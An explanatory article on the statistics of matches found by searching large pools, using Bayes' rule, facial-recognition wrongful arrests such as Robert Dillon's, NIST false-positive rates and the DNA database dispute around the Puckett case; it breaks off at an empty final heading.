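# How Much Weight to Give a Match Found by an AI Search of a Huge Pool

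## What a match is and how base rates affect it

Investigators have long compared traces such as bloodstains, fingerprints and photographs with files on known people. AI systems now compare one face, account or pattern with millions of records. The people, records or items that a system searches are its candidate pool. A candidate that the system returns as a match is a hit, whether or not it is the right one. How much weight a hit deserves depends on how closely the candidate fits, how many other people would fit just as well, and how probable it was before the search that this candidate was the right one. Statisticians and lawyers worked out much of this reasoning in arguments over blood types and DNA, and it applies equally to the output of an AI system.

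In late 2023, police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had reportedly tried to lure a young girl out of a McDonald's. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran pictures of the suspect through a facial recognition program, and the investigating officer recorded "a 93% match on facial features to Robert Dwayne Dillon" in his notes. Dillon, a commercial crabber, lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers and says he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. A sheriff's deputy arrested him in August 2024. This account comes from the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in Dillon's suit against the police, filed with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union, so it gives one side. Prosecutors dropped the case weeks after the arrest, according to ABC News's *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology led to wrongful arrest* (2026). His lawyers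 say the program compared the image with "millions of photos", according to Orlando Weekly's *Florida law enforcement relied too heavily on AI*.

A match means that two records agree, within the limits of the test. A forensic DNA test examines a limited number of places on the genome where people tend to differ. Donnelly and Friedman (1999) point out in *DNA Database Searches and the Legal Consumption of Scientific Evidence* that more than one person can agree with a crime sample at all of these places. For the tests of their day, they put the typical chance of such agreement between one in millions and one in many billions. A face search is looser. The program reduces each face to a numerical template, measures how close the templates are, and lists the nearest candidates. Some face is always the nearest, even if the person being sought is not in the pool.

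### What "99% confident" can mean

A figure such as "99% confident" or "93% match" can mean at least four different things. An officer who reads it may think it is the probability that the system has found the right person.

The number reported with a match may be a similarity score, which measures how close two templates are. The scale depends on the system's design. According to the ACLU, scores can be percentages, numbers between zero and 1,000, or something else. A score of 93% therefore does not mean a 93% chance that two pictures show the same person. Dillon's 93% was apparently a similarity score.

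A claim of 99% accuracy may instead describe how rarely the system wrongly matches two different people. If it does so in 1 of every 100 such comparisons, its false-match rate is 1%. Forensic scientists use a closely related figure, the random match probability (p). This is the chance that an unrelated person who is not the source of a trace would match it. The source is the person or item the trace came from. Neither figure gives the chance that a particular person who matched is not the source.

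A likelihood ratio (LR) is the probability of the evidence if the candidate is the source, divided by its probability if the candidate is not. If a true source would match 99 times in 100 and a stranger once in 100, a match has an LR of 99. The higher the LR, the more strongly the evidence favours the candidate being the source. When the true source is certain to match, the LR is 1/p, where p is the probability that a stranger matches. A blurred image lowers the LR if it makes the system more likely to miss the true source.

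The officer wants the posterior probability, which is the probability that the candidate is the source, given the match and everything else known about the case. The prior probability is the same probability before the match came in. No program can work out the posterior from two pictures alone, because the posterior also depends on who else could have been there and what other evidence there is.

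### Bayes' rule in whole numbers

Bayes' rule connects the prior to the posterior. It is easiest to use with odds, which set the chances for a hypothesis beside the chances against it, so that a probability of 1 in 5 becomes odds of 1 to 4. In that form the rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Suppose that a trace matches one unrelated person in a million, that the real source is certain to match, and that about 5 million people could have left it. The police test one man and he matches, but they have no other evidence about him. Before the test, he was no more likely to be the source than anyone else, so his prior odds were about 1 to 5 million. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio (LR) of 1 million gives odds of about 1 to 5. The probability that he is the source is 1 in 6, or about 17%.

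Counting the expected matches gives the same result. Among 5 million people who are not the source, about five will match by chance. The source is certain to match, so there are about six matching people, only one of whom left the trace.

The calculation leaves out laboratory and software errors, as well as close relatives, who are more likely than strangers to match. It also assumes that nobody has compared the other 5 million people with the trace. If a search has already ruled many of them out, the odds change, and statisticians long disputed how to treat such searches of DNA databases. The 5 million possible sources are also not the same as the candidate pool. Anyone who might have walked into that McDonald's was a possible source, but a police search covers only people whose photographs are in the database.

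Suppose instead that an eyewitness and a trail of blood already connect a man with the crime, and detectives put his odds of being the source at 1 to 10 before the test. The same match raises those odds to 100,000 to 1. Donnelly and Friedman call this a confirmation case and contrast it with a trawl, where someone first becomes a suspect because of the match. They hold that the match is no weaker as evidence in a trawl. The person it points to may still be less likely to be the source, because his odds started much lower.

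Evidence can also lower the odds. According to the ACLU, the restaurant's manager told police that the man on the footage was a regular customer, but Dillon lived 300 miles away. Suppose that a regular customer is 100 times less likely to live that far away than a chance lookalike from a statewide pool. The distance then has an LR of 1/100, and a candidate with odds of 1 to 5 after the match falls to 1 to 500. Police also asked for licence plate records, and no reader in the county had captured either of Dillon's vehicles around the day of the incident. This lowers the odds further, but it is weaker evidence because a car can miss the readers and a man can travel without his car.

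### Two ways to misread a match

In *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, Thompson and Schumann (1987) gave names to two opposite mistakes they had heard from practising lawyers.

The prosecutor's fallacy is to treat a small chance of a coincidental match as an equally small chance of innocence. Thompson and Schumann report that an experienced deputy district attorney insisted to one of them that if a defendant shares the perpetrator's blood type with 10% of the population, there is a 90% chance that he is guilty. They responded with an analogy. Suppose that every lawyer owns a briefcase and that one person in ten in the general population does. By the prosecutor's logic, a man with a briefcase is 90% likely to be a lawyer, which is plainly wrong because people who are not lawyers far outnumber lawyers.

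The prosecutor left out the base rate, which is the share of a population that has the property being sought, before considering the new evidence. Suppose an office building has 1,000 people in it. If 10 are lawyers, all with briefcases, and a tenth of the other 990 also carry one, then 109 people have briefcases, and a person with a briefcase has about a 9% chance of being a lawyer. If 500 of the 1,000 were lawyers instead, the same evidence would give a chance of 500 out of 550, or 91%.

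So the prosecutor's 90% is nearly right when the odds were even to begin with. Subtracting the rarity of a trait from one in effect assumes that the suspect was already about as likely as not to be guilty. In Thompson and Schumann's example, the prior probability is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. A blood type with an LR of 10 raises those odds to 10 to 4, and the probability to 71%. The prosecutor's error is far larger when the suspect began as one of 5 million people. The prosecutor would subtract one in a million from one and announce a probability of 99.9999%, when the correct answer is 17%.

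The defence attorney's fallacy is to dismiss a match because other people would match as well. In the case of the 5 million, defence counsel would tell the jury that the match is irrelevant because five innocent people share the trait. The count is right, but the match has cut the field from 5 million people to about six and multiplied the odds that this man is guilty by a million. Thompson and Schumann make the same point about a city of a million people where 10,000 share a blood type, noting that the great majority of those 10,000 are not suspects in the case. They add that several appellate judges seem to have accepted the fallacious argument.

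The other evidence also makes some of the six more likely than others. Suppose phone records place the man near the scene, and such records are 100 times as probable if he is the source as if he is not. His odds of being the source rise from 1:5 to 20:1, a probability of about 95%. Without the match, the same records would have left his odds at 1:50,000. Multiplying the odds by 100 is valid here because the man's resemblance to the trace could not have caused an error in the phone records.

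### Source, offence and the use of a lead

Even a 95% probability that the man is the source would leave open whether he committed an offence. Donnelly and Friedman write that DNA evidence cannot answer that question, although guilt presumably looks much more likely once a jury accepts that the defendant left the sample. Thompson and Schumann avoid this question by assuming that identity is the only issue in the case, but often it is not. A customer may have touched a shop counter the day before a robbery, and a person who hands a forged cheque to a bank teller may have been deceived by whoever wrote it.

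The probability that a man left the trace and committed the offence is the probability that he left it multiplied by the probability that he is guilty if he did. If the chance that he left it is 1 in 6, and half of the people who leave such a trace do so innocently, the chance that he left it and committed the offence is 1 in 12. If only the person who left the trace could have committed the offence, the probability that he is guilty cannot exceed the probability that he left it.

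Odds of 1 to 5 are a good reason to find out where a man was that night, though a poor reason to arrest him. A hit that investigators use to decide where to look next is a lead, and police rules commonly allow hits to be used only as leads. The order in force at Jacksonville Beach described results from Florida's shared face database as "strictly investigative leads", though, as the ACLU complains, it gave officers no concrete guidance on how to confirm or exclude a lead. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the database, told ABC News that results are "never 'matches'". A template policy for police departments from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) states that facial recognition does not by itself establish probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest.

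In November 2026, S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Police in the city of Florence had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he was not at the bank at the time. Osorio is suing the detective, whom he accuses of relying on a face match alone. Meredith refused to dismiss the suit, but has not yet decided whether the detective did what Osorio alleges.

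### Trace searches and screening

Dillon's name came from a trace search, a search for the one source of a known trace. One man was on the footage, so in a list of ten different candidates at least nine are wrong, and all ten are wrong if his photograph is not in the database. The prior depends on how many people could have left the trace and on what else the police know about each of them.

In screening, by contrast, a system scores a whole population to find an unknown number of targets, as when a bank checks every account for signs of fraud. The bank doesn't start with a single trace to match, and any number of its customers, or none, may be fraudsters, so several hits can be right at once. If the bank knows nothing else about an account, the prior probability of fraud is the base rate.

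Suppose a bank has a million accounts, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and a system that flags 99% of the fraudulent accounts and 1% of the honest ones. The system will flag 990 fraudulent accounts and 9,990 honest ones, so only about 9% of the flagged accounts are fraudulent. This share is called the system's precision. If 100,000 of the accounts were fraudulent, the same system would have a precision of about 92%. The bank therefore needs an estimate of how common fraud is among its accounts before it can tell how likely a flagged account is to be fraudulent.

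## How chance matches multiply as a search grows

The bank in the last example wrongly flagged 9,990 customers because it had 999,000 honest accounts and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The same multiplication applies to any large search. If the pool holds N wrong candidates and each has probability p of matching, the expected number of false hits is N × p. A search of 12 million faces at a false-match rate of one in a million returns 12 false hits on average.

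The chance of getting at least one false hit takes another step. A wrong candidate fails to match with probability 1 − p. If the comparisons are independent, all N candidates fail to match with probability (1 − p)^N, which gives

chance of at least one false hit = 1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

The approximation holds when p is small, and e is about 2.718. At a false-match rate of one in a million, the two quantities grow like this:

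| Wrong candidates in the pool | Expected false hits | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 12 million | 12 | 99.9994% |

The middle column is a count, though people often read it as a probability. A blog post on DNA statistics, *The value of cold-hits in DNA identification (2)*, gives the example of a database of ten people and a profile that one person in ten shares. N × p is 1, but the formula gives only a 65% chance of at least one match.

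The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition programs, directly measures the rate in the right-hand column. *Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) explains that testers search for people they know to be absent from the pool. The share of these searches that still return a hit above the threshold is the false positive identification rate (FPIR).

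Keeping the FPIR low in a large pool takes a very strict threshold. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, calculated that for only 1 in 400 searches of 12 million people to give a false hit, each comparison could give a false match only about once in 5 billion times. Real pools can be larger. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, mention the 49 million photographs searched before the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Michigan, and the more than 70 billion images that the company Clearview AI advertises. At that error rate, about 1 in 100 searches of the Michigan pool would give a false hit. Every search of 70 billion images would give about 14 false hits, though several could show the same person.

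These calculations treat a search as N separate comparisons. Most face search programs work that way, but NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* describes a significant minority that do not. Some of them adjust their scores so that the FPIR stays constant as the pool grows. Finding the FPIR of such a program requires a test on a pool of realistic size.

### Comparing everyone with everyone

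In 2001 a forensic scientist in Arizona reported that two unrelated men in a DNA database matched at nine of the 13 places tested on the genome. The other four places would still have ruled out either man as the source of a stain left by the other. The nine-place profile had an estimated frequency of 1 in 754 million among white people, yet the database held only about 65,000 profiles. When the Arizona Department of Public Safety searched the database, it found 122 pairs that matched at nine places, 20 at ten and one at 12.

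The figure of 1 in 754 million is the chance that another person has one particular profile. But the Arizona comparison would have turned up any two profiles that agreed, and its 65,493 profiles make 65,493 × 65,492 / 2 pairs, or about 2.1 billion. Statisticians call this the birthday problem. If you are in a room of 23 people, the chance that somebody else shares your birthday is about 6%. But 23 people make 253 pairs, and the chance that at least one pair shares a birthday is just over 50%.

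The nine matching places could also be any nine of the 13. Suppose that two unrelated people match at each place one time in 13, independently of the other places. They would match at nine places named in advance about once in 10.6 billion pairs. But there are 715 ways to choose nine places out of 13, so the chance of matching at exactly nine, whichever they are, is about 1 in 20 million. Among 2.1 billion pairs, that gives about 105 expected matches, close to the 122 in Arizona. The same calculation gives only three or four pairs at ten places, but Arizona had 20. Some of the extra pairs may be close relatives, and some places vary less between people than others.

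A trace search in the same database makes about 65,000 comparisons, not 2.1 billion, and normally uses every place that the laboratory could read. The Arizona pairs are therefore a poor guide to how often a crime stain will match the wrong person. They are more relevant to systems that look for any two matching records, such as a check for people who hold two driving licences. If such a check compared 12 million photographs with one another at a false-match rate of one in a million, it would produce about 72 million false pairs.

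### Matching any 15 of 1,000 attributes

Flexible criteria can have an even larger effect. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) imagines a system that checks people against 1,000 suspicious attributes, such as places visited or payments made. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each attribute, and the system flags anyone who matches at least 15.

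If investigators had named the 15 attributes beforehand, an innocent person would match them all with probability 0.005^15, or about 3 × 10^-35. A false alert would then be practically impossible even if the system checked everyone on Earth. But the system accepts any 15 attributes, and there are about 7 × 10^32 ways to choose 15 out of 1,000. Multiplying the two numbers gives about 0.02. For exactly 15 matches, the other 985 attributes must also fail to match, which has a probability of about 0.7% and reduces the result to 0.00015. Adding the chances of 16 or more matches gives a probability of about 0.0002 that an innocent person matches at least 15 attributes.

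Pollanen considers 1,000 attributes, each with a 0.5% chance of matching an innocent person, which gives five chance matches per person on average. The Poisson distribution, a standard approximation for counts of rare events, puts the probability of 15 or more matches at 0.000226. A system that flags anyone with at least 15 matches would therefore produce about 226 false alerts in a city of a million innocent people. The exact calculation gives about 216, so the approximation makes little difference.

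The model assumes that attributes match independently and that everyone has the same match rate, but neither assumption is likely to be true in practice. A courier who passes one flagged address probably passes several, so some people have far more than five matches even if the average stays the same. Pollanen's rough estimate is that 10,000 map squares covering a city may carry only as much information as 64 independent squares.

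Greater exposure to surveillance can also increase false alerts. In another of Pollanen's examples, the system checks 100 attributes and flags anyone with three or more matches. A neighbourhood of 100,000 people with a match rate of 0.5% per attribute gets about 1,400 false alerts. A neighbourhood of the same size with a rate of 2%, perhaps because it has more cameras, gets about 32,300.

Pollanen also assumes that one person's matches are independent of another's. If false alerts instead cluster, but each person's own false-alert rate stays the same, a false alert somewhere in the population becomes less likely, although Pollanen writes that dependence would make it more likely. For example, a street festival next to a flagged address may trigger alerts for many people together, but the expected number of alerts does not change, so more days will have none. Pollanen has not tested the model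 against operational surveillance data, which are usually secret or proprietary, so the 226 illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate for any real system.

### Repeated searches

Each new search can produce another false hit. If the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 1%, searching for 10,000 people who are not in the pool will produce false hits for about 100 of them. A shop that scans every customer against a watchlist can reach such numbers quickly. Hom and colleagues cite the US Federal Trade Commission's finding that a face recognition system used by the pharmacy chain Rite Aid generated thousands of false matches.

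People who request a search can't always tell how many searches the program runs. A program analysing a video may lose track of someone and search again when it finds her. Hom and colleagues show how one woman in a single clip can set off three searches this way. NIST counts at most one false hit per person when it calculates the FPIR for video, so that rate covers all three searches together.

An investigator can also repeat a search deliberately. Suppose a detective makes five versions of a blurred photograph, brightening one and sharpening another, and runs each against three databases. If each of the 15 searches independently has a 1% chance of a false hit, the chance of at least one false hit is about 14%. The real figure is probably lower, because a man who resembles the original photograph will often resemble the edited versions too. If the edits made no difference at all, there would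 in effect be only three searches, and the chance would be about 3%. For the same reason, if two versions of the photograph match the same man, the second match adds little evidence that he is the right one.

### Why the best wrong candidate gets better

The searches described so far returned only candidates above a threshold, so a search for someone who wasn't in the pool could come back empty. Many police searches have no such cut-off. Grother and colleagues note that the threshold is effectively zero when investigators use face recognition to generate leads, since human reviewers are supposed to examine the candidates. NIST tests this kind of search separately, and every search in that test returns a candidate, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*.

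If the person sought is not in the pool, the top candidate is the best lookalike in it. Suppose one stranger in 500 resembles the target to a certain degree. A pool of 500 strangers will contain about one such person, while a pool of 24,000 will contain about 48, and the closest of those 48 is likely to be a much better likeness. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) found that when face matchers searched a pool, the best wrong match typically scored higher than a comparison between two different people picked without a search.

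Argueta and colleagues measured how the similarity of the best wrong match changes with pool size. They searched police booking photographs of Black men for up to eight target faces, leaving out every picture of the target. The average similarity of the top candidate rose from 0.181 in a pool of 500 images to 0.249 in a pool of 5,000 and 0.406 in a pool of about 24,000, on a scale where 1 means the templates point in exactly the same direction. The direction of this change fits the arithmetic, but with so few targets, only the difference between the smallest and largest pools was statistically significant. The largest pool also came from a later release of the photograph collection, so its size may not explain the whole increase.

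Lookalikes can also push the right person out of first place. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, ran each search through ten separately trained versions of a face matcher and recorded how often all ten put the same person first. In searches for people who were in the pool, using photographs reduced to 14 by 14 pixels, all ten agreed 46.3% of the time when the pool held 2,500 people and 33.2% when it held 12,500. With the original, sharp photographs, they agreed almost every time at both sizes. Image quality affected agreement far more than pool size did in these tests.

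Older experiments support this. In *Face Identification in Large Galleries*, Vareto, Costa and Schwartz (2016) added up to 10,000 strangers to a pool, and their program ranked the right person first notably less often, though it used a method that predates today's matchers. In *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size* (2019), the error rate for comparing two records hardly changed as the pool grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, but finding the right person became harder. Keeping the success rate level took more measurements per face. The number needed rose with the logarithm of the pool size, so each tenfold increase in the pool required roughly the same number of extra measurements.

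A good photograph gives modern matchers enough information to search very large pools accurately. In NIST's 2021 tests, the best programs failed to rank the right person first in only about 0.1% of searches of 12 million good-quality portraits, and miss rates generally rose slowly as the pool grew. That result applies to people who are in the pool. Argueta and colleagues describe earlier work by Pangelinan and others in which adding people raised the scores of wrong matches but left those of correct matches largely unchanged. A larger pool therefore does little harm to a search for someone who is in it, provided the picture is good, but it makes the wrong matches returned for someone who is absent look more convincing.

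Judging by the total size of the pool can exaggerate the risk of a chance match, because lookalikes usually come from the same demographic group as the target. Argueta and colleagues note that doubling the number of men in a database makes searches for men less accurate but has no noticeable effect on searches for women.

### Below and above one expected false hit

Pollanen distinguishes searches in which N × p is far below 1 from those in which it is far above 1. A full modern DNA profile may have a random match probability of around one in a trillion. In a search of a million such profiles, the expected number of false hits is about one in a million, and a false hit would still be very unlikely if the database doubled in size. By contrast, the system that flags any 15 attributes is expected to produce 226 false alerts in a population of a million. Pollanen argues that statisticians who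 disagreed about DNA database searches were each right about one of these situations.

False alerts can go from rare to very common quickly as a system checks more attributes. If Pollanen's system keeps its threshold of 15 matches but checks only 500 attributes, the Poisson formula gives about 0.07 false alerts per million people. With 1,000 attributes it gives 226, and with 2,000 about 83,000. An agency that keeps adding data sources without raising the threshold may therefore see very few false alerts for years and then more than it can handle.

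As with the bank's fraud alerts, the share of correct hits also depends on how many real targets there are. If Pollanen's city contains one target and the system is sure to flag him, only 1 alert in 227 is correct. Even when N × p is small, most hits can be false. Suppose a search has 0.01 expected false hits, but the person sought has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the pool. Over many such searches, false hits will outnumber correct ones by about ten to one.

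DNA searches do not always have a full profile, either. A damaged stain may yield results at only a few places in the DNA. If one person in a million would match at those places, a search of a million unrelated people will produce one false hit on average.

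## The dispute over matches found by searching DNA databases

John Puckett went on trial in California in 2008 because of a partial DNA profile of about that rarity. Decades after the 1972 rape and murder of Diana Sylvester, investigators had compared DNA from the crime with 338,000 profiles in a database, and only Puckett's matched. An expert witness estimated that 1 in 1.1 million white men would match by chance. Bicka Barlow, the DNA expert for the defence, multiplied that probability by the size of the database and got about 1 in 3. According to Probably?'s *False positives*, a post on a statistics blog, the only other evidence was that Puckett had earlier convictions for rape and had been in the area at the time.

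Both figures are correct. The first is the random match probability, and the second is the expected number of false hits if the killer was not in the database. When Puckett went to trial, statisticians had been arguing for 16 years about which figure measures the strength of a match found by a search.

### The recommendations of 1992 and 1996

The dispute goes back to *DNA Technology in Forensic Science* (1992), a report by a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. The committee warned that a database search tests many hypotheses at once, which makes a chance match more likely. It considered correcting the statistics for the number of comparisons, but doubted that anyone could estimate the frequency of a profile accurately enough. It instead proposed that police use the match as grounds for taking a blood sample, that the laboratory test places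 on the genome not used in the search, and that the jury hear only how rare the profile was at those places.

A fresh test removes the effect of the search but discards the evidence from the first match. In an example from Donnelly and Friedman, a search of 100,000 profiles finds one match with a random match probability (p) of 1 in 10 million. The second test also matches, with a p of 1 in a million. Together they give a p of 1 in 10 trillion, but the jury would hear only "1 in a million". Sometimes the first test uses up the stain, so no second test is possible. Balding and Donnelly (1996) add in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified Through a Database Search* that courts do not usually treat fingerprints or photographs this way when police find a suspect by searching a file.

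A second committee withdrew the proposal in the National Research Council's *The Evaluation of Forensic DNA Evidence* (1996). The committee compared the problem to tossing 20 coins. The chance that all of them land heads is about one in a million, so 20 heads would make you suspect the coins. But if you repeat the experiment often enough, 20 heads will eventually turn up even with fair coins. The committee thought that a database search resembled the repeated experiment, so it recommended multiplying p by N, the number of people in the database. A match with a p of 1 in a million, found among 1,000 people, would be presented to the jury as 1 in 1,000.

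Donnelly and Friedman reply with a different experiment. Someone drops a coin known to be biased into a piggy bank. You take out a handful, toss each coin 20 times, and find one that always lands heads while the others land heads about half the time. The more ordinary coins you have tested, the surer you can be that this is the biased one. In the committee's version there may be no biased coin, but here you know there is one, just as you know that somebody left a crime stain. An investigator who searches records without knowing whether anyone has done anything wrong is closer to the committee's position, and has to allow in the prior for the possibility that nobody has.

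Anders Stockmarr, a statistician at the University of Copenhagen, rejected the coin argument but arrived at the same correction in the journal *Biometrics* in 1999. He compared the hypothesis that the source is in the database with the hypothesis that he is not, both of which anyone could state before the search. The source will match if he is in the database; otherwise, any one of N innocent people could supply the single match, each with probability p. Everyone else must fail to match in both cases, so that factor cancels, and the likelihood ratio (LR) is 1/(Np). For Puckett, the LR is 3.25, compared with 1.1 million for a suspect whom police had tested on his own.

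### Why a search could make a match stronger

Balding and Donnelly compare the hypothesis that the suspect is the source with the hypothesis that he is not. Testing 337,999 other people does not make an innocent man more likely to match, so the LR starts at 1/p, as it would without a search. The search also rules out everyone who failed to match, which raises the LR a little.

The effect is easiest to see in a small population. *A Bayesian network approach to the database search problem in criminal proceedings* (Biedermann, Vuille and Taroni, 2012) describes an island where one inhabitant left a stain and about 1% of people have the matching profile. Suppose the island has 101 inhabitants, all equally likely to be the source, and police test one man, who matches. On average, one of the other 100 would match by chance, so the probability that he is the source is 50%. If police then test 50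 of the others and none matches, the expected number of chance matches among the remaining 50 is only 0.5, so the probability rises to 67%, and it reaches 100% if those 50 are also tested and none matches.

In general, let n be the number of people who could have left the stain, N of whom are in the database. If all n were equally likely before the search and exactly one person matches, then

LR that he is the source = (1/p) × (n − 1)/(n − N)

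If there are 2 million possible sources, searching a database of 1,000 multiplies the likelihood ratio by only 1.0005, and searching a database of 338,000 multiplies it by 1.2. Biedermann and colleagues say the prevalent and best-supported view is that a search tends to strengthen the case, though they note that some professional bodies were still recommending otherwise.

Balding and Donnelly consider a database of everyone on earth. If exactly one profile matched and the laboratory had made no mistake, that person must be the source. Yet N × p would be larger than for any other database, so the correction would make the match appear worthless. The 1996 committee accepted that a search of the whole population should establish who the source is, but Donnelly and Friedman complain that it gave no rule for when a database is large enough to reverse the correction.

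This example shows that 1/(Np) alone cannot measure the strength of the case against the person who matched. It is a weaker objection to Stockmarr's full calculation, which also includes the prior odds that the database contains the source. Those odds grow with the database and become infinite when it contains everyone. The example also assumes that only one person matches, but with Puckett's p of 1 in 1.1 million, a search of 8 billion people would return more than 7,000 matches.

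Multiplying by N also makes the order of events matter. Suppose an unreliable eyewitness picks out a man and his DNA then matches, or a database search finds him first and the same eyewitness then picks him out. The jury has the same two pieces of evidence either way, so Balding and Donnelly see no reason for it to reach a different conclusion. Under the 1996 rule, police who already had a matching suspect would weaken their case if they ran his profile against a database as a precaution and found no other match. The problem would be even worse in many ordinary investigations, because detectives often test one suspect after another. If they were always going to continue until somebody matched, a match would prove nothing by the same reasoning, because it was certain to happen.

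The argument about order holds only if the first piece of evidence does not influence the second, and Donnelly and Friedman accept that it may. Police and witnesses who know of a DNA match may be eager to confirm it, so an identification made afterwards can deserve less weight than one made before. This weakens the identification but not the DNA match. The jury also needs to know about every match. If the search found two men and the police mentioned only one, that omission would matter more than the order of testing.

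Balding and Donnelly also object that the people in the database "are not collectively on trial". A jury has to decide about one man, and the chance that somebody in the database would match if everyone in it were innocent has little bearing on his case. This seems right for a jury. But other decisions do concern everyone in the database: whether to run such searches, how rare a profile must be before police act on a hit, and how many innocent people they can justify visiting.

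### The case for counting the whole database

In the Puckett search, N × p was 0.31. If the killer was not in the database, there was a 26% chance that at least one innocent person would match. If California had run 100 searches like it in cases where the source was absent, about 26 would have produced a false hit. In each of those cases, a prosecutor could truthfully have told the jury that the chance of a random match was 1 in 1.1 million. An agency that wants to limit how often it accuses innocent people needs to know N × p, not just p.

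*Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (Pawitan, 2022) uses a card trick to explain why a match from a search feels weaker. A magician puts one card aside, face down, and asks you to name any card. You name the ten of diamonds, he turns over the card, and it is the one you named. You would be much less impressed if he had looked through the deck for the ten of diamonds and held it up.

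The comparison is limited because a search of a full deck always finds the ten of diamonds, while a search of a database of innocent people will very rarely find a profile that one person in a trillion shares. Pawitan concludes that the likelihood ratio is 1/p with or without a search, and that the surprise comes from what people expected beforehand.

He also rejects the small increase that comes from ruling out other people in the search. If the database contained only newborn babies, he argues, any match would have to be false, but Donnelly and Friedman's formula would still give an LR of 1/p. Their method accounts for this in the prior odds, which are zero because no baby could have committed the crime. The posterior odds are therefore also zero, whatever the LR.

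### Two routes to the same probability

Although their figures of 1.1 million and 3.25 are far apart, both sides should give the same answer about Puckett. Suppose that 2 million people, including everyone in the database, could have left the DNA, and that before the search each was equally likely to be the source. The figure of 2 million is an assumption to show how the calculation works.

The search tested 338,000 of these people and left 1,662,000 untested. At a chance-match rate of 1 in 1.1 million, the untested people would include 1.51 chance matches on average. The odds that Puckett is the source are therefore 1 to 1.51, a probability of about 40%.

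Stockmarr's method starts with the search's coverage, which is the probability that the database contains the true source. Here the coverage is 338,000 out of 2 million, or 16.9%, which gives prior odds of 0.203. Multiplying these by 3.25 again gives posterior odds of 0.66.

| | "Puckett is the source" | "The source is in the database" |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1 to 1,999,999 | 0.203 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.32 million | 3.25 |
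| Posterior odds | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Posterior probability | 40% | 40% |

The results agree because Puckett was the only person in the database who matched. Once everyone else in it has been ruled out, "the source is in the database" and "Puckett is the source" mean the same thing. Before the search, the first statement was 338,000 times as probable as the second, and its lower LR offsets that difference. An appendix to the National Research Council's 1996 report gives a formula for the same posterior odds, but the committee's main recommendation was only to correct p.

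In *The evidential value in the DNA database search controversy* (2003), Meester and Sjerps proposed that statisticians should focus on the posterior odds. They based this on a related puzzle about a crime with two stains. Suppose two of 1,000 possible people committed the crime and each left a stain, and a suspect matches one of the stains, which 1 person in 100 would match by chance. The likelihood ratio (LR) is about 100 for the hypothesis that he left that particular stain, but 50 for the hypothesis that he was one of the two culprits, so an LR means little unless the two hypotheses it compares are stated. The posterior odds are about 1 to 10 either way, because the second hypothesis was twice as probable to begin with.

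In *Biometrics* in 2007, Geir Storvik and Thore Egeland showed that N × p is approximately a p-value, the probability of a result at least as striking as the one observed if the hypothesis being tested is true. They argued that a better classical test would take account of what the search found, and that such a test leads back to the LR and the posterior probability.

Agreement about the method still leaves the 2 million to justify. With the same match and the same database, Puckett's probability of being the source depends heavily on how many people could have left the DNA:

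| Possible sources | Odds that Puckett is the source | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 6.8 | 87% |
| 1 million | 1.7 | 62% |
| 2 million | 0.66 | 40% |
| 5 million | 0.24 | 19% |
| 10 million | 0.11 | 10% |

The calculation also assumes that everyone in the database could have committed a murder in 1972. Some of them were probably children then, or not yet born, so ruling them out doesn't make Puckett's guilt more likely. If Puckett were the only person in the database who could have done it, the odds would fall to 0.55 and the probability to about 35%. So ruling out the other people in the database, an effect statisticians debated for years, raises the probability by at most five percentage points here.

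The other evidence matters more. If Puckett's record and his presence in the area made him ten times as likely to be the killer as the average untested person, the odds that he was the killer would rise to 6.6 to 1, a probability of 87%. A second match would have lowered the probability. If two men in the database had matched and no other evidence distinguished them, the probability would have been about 28% for each.

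### Trawls and confirmations

Donnelly and Friedman calculate how much prior suspicion a confirmation case needs to end with higher odds than a trawl. With 2 million possible sources and a database of 338,000, the suspect needs to seem only 1.2 times as likely as the average person to be the source before he is tested. If the database held half of all possible sources, he would need to seem twice as likely. Nearly anyone detectives have a reason to test will meet that threshold.

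Donnelly and Friedman treat the two cases as ends of a continuum. Police may have five suspects and test them all, which amounts to searching a very small database whose members each have a fairly high prior. This is one reason they reject any rule that treats the evidence differently once a case counts as a trawl. Nobody could say how much earlier suspicion should be enough to avoid the correction, and a tiny difference in suspicion crossing that threshold would change the reported figure by a factor of N.

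A match can also point to someone whom the other evidence tends to clear. Donnelly and Friedman's example is *Regina v. Adams*, an English rape case that the Court of Appeal decided in 1997. The DNA matched, and Adams lived and worked in the general area, but there was almost nothing else against him. The victim did not pick him out of a line-up, and she had described a man in his early twenties but thought Adams looked to be in his forties. His girlfriend testified that he had been with her all night. This evidence lowers the odds that Adams was the source, although it does not weaken the DNA match itself. Balding and Donnelly likewise warn that the overall case may be much weaker after a database search even when the DNA evidence is slightly stronger.

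### What American juries hear

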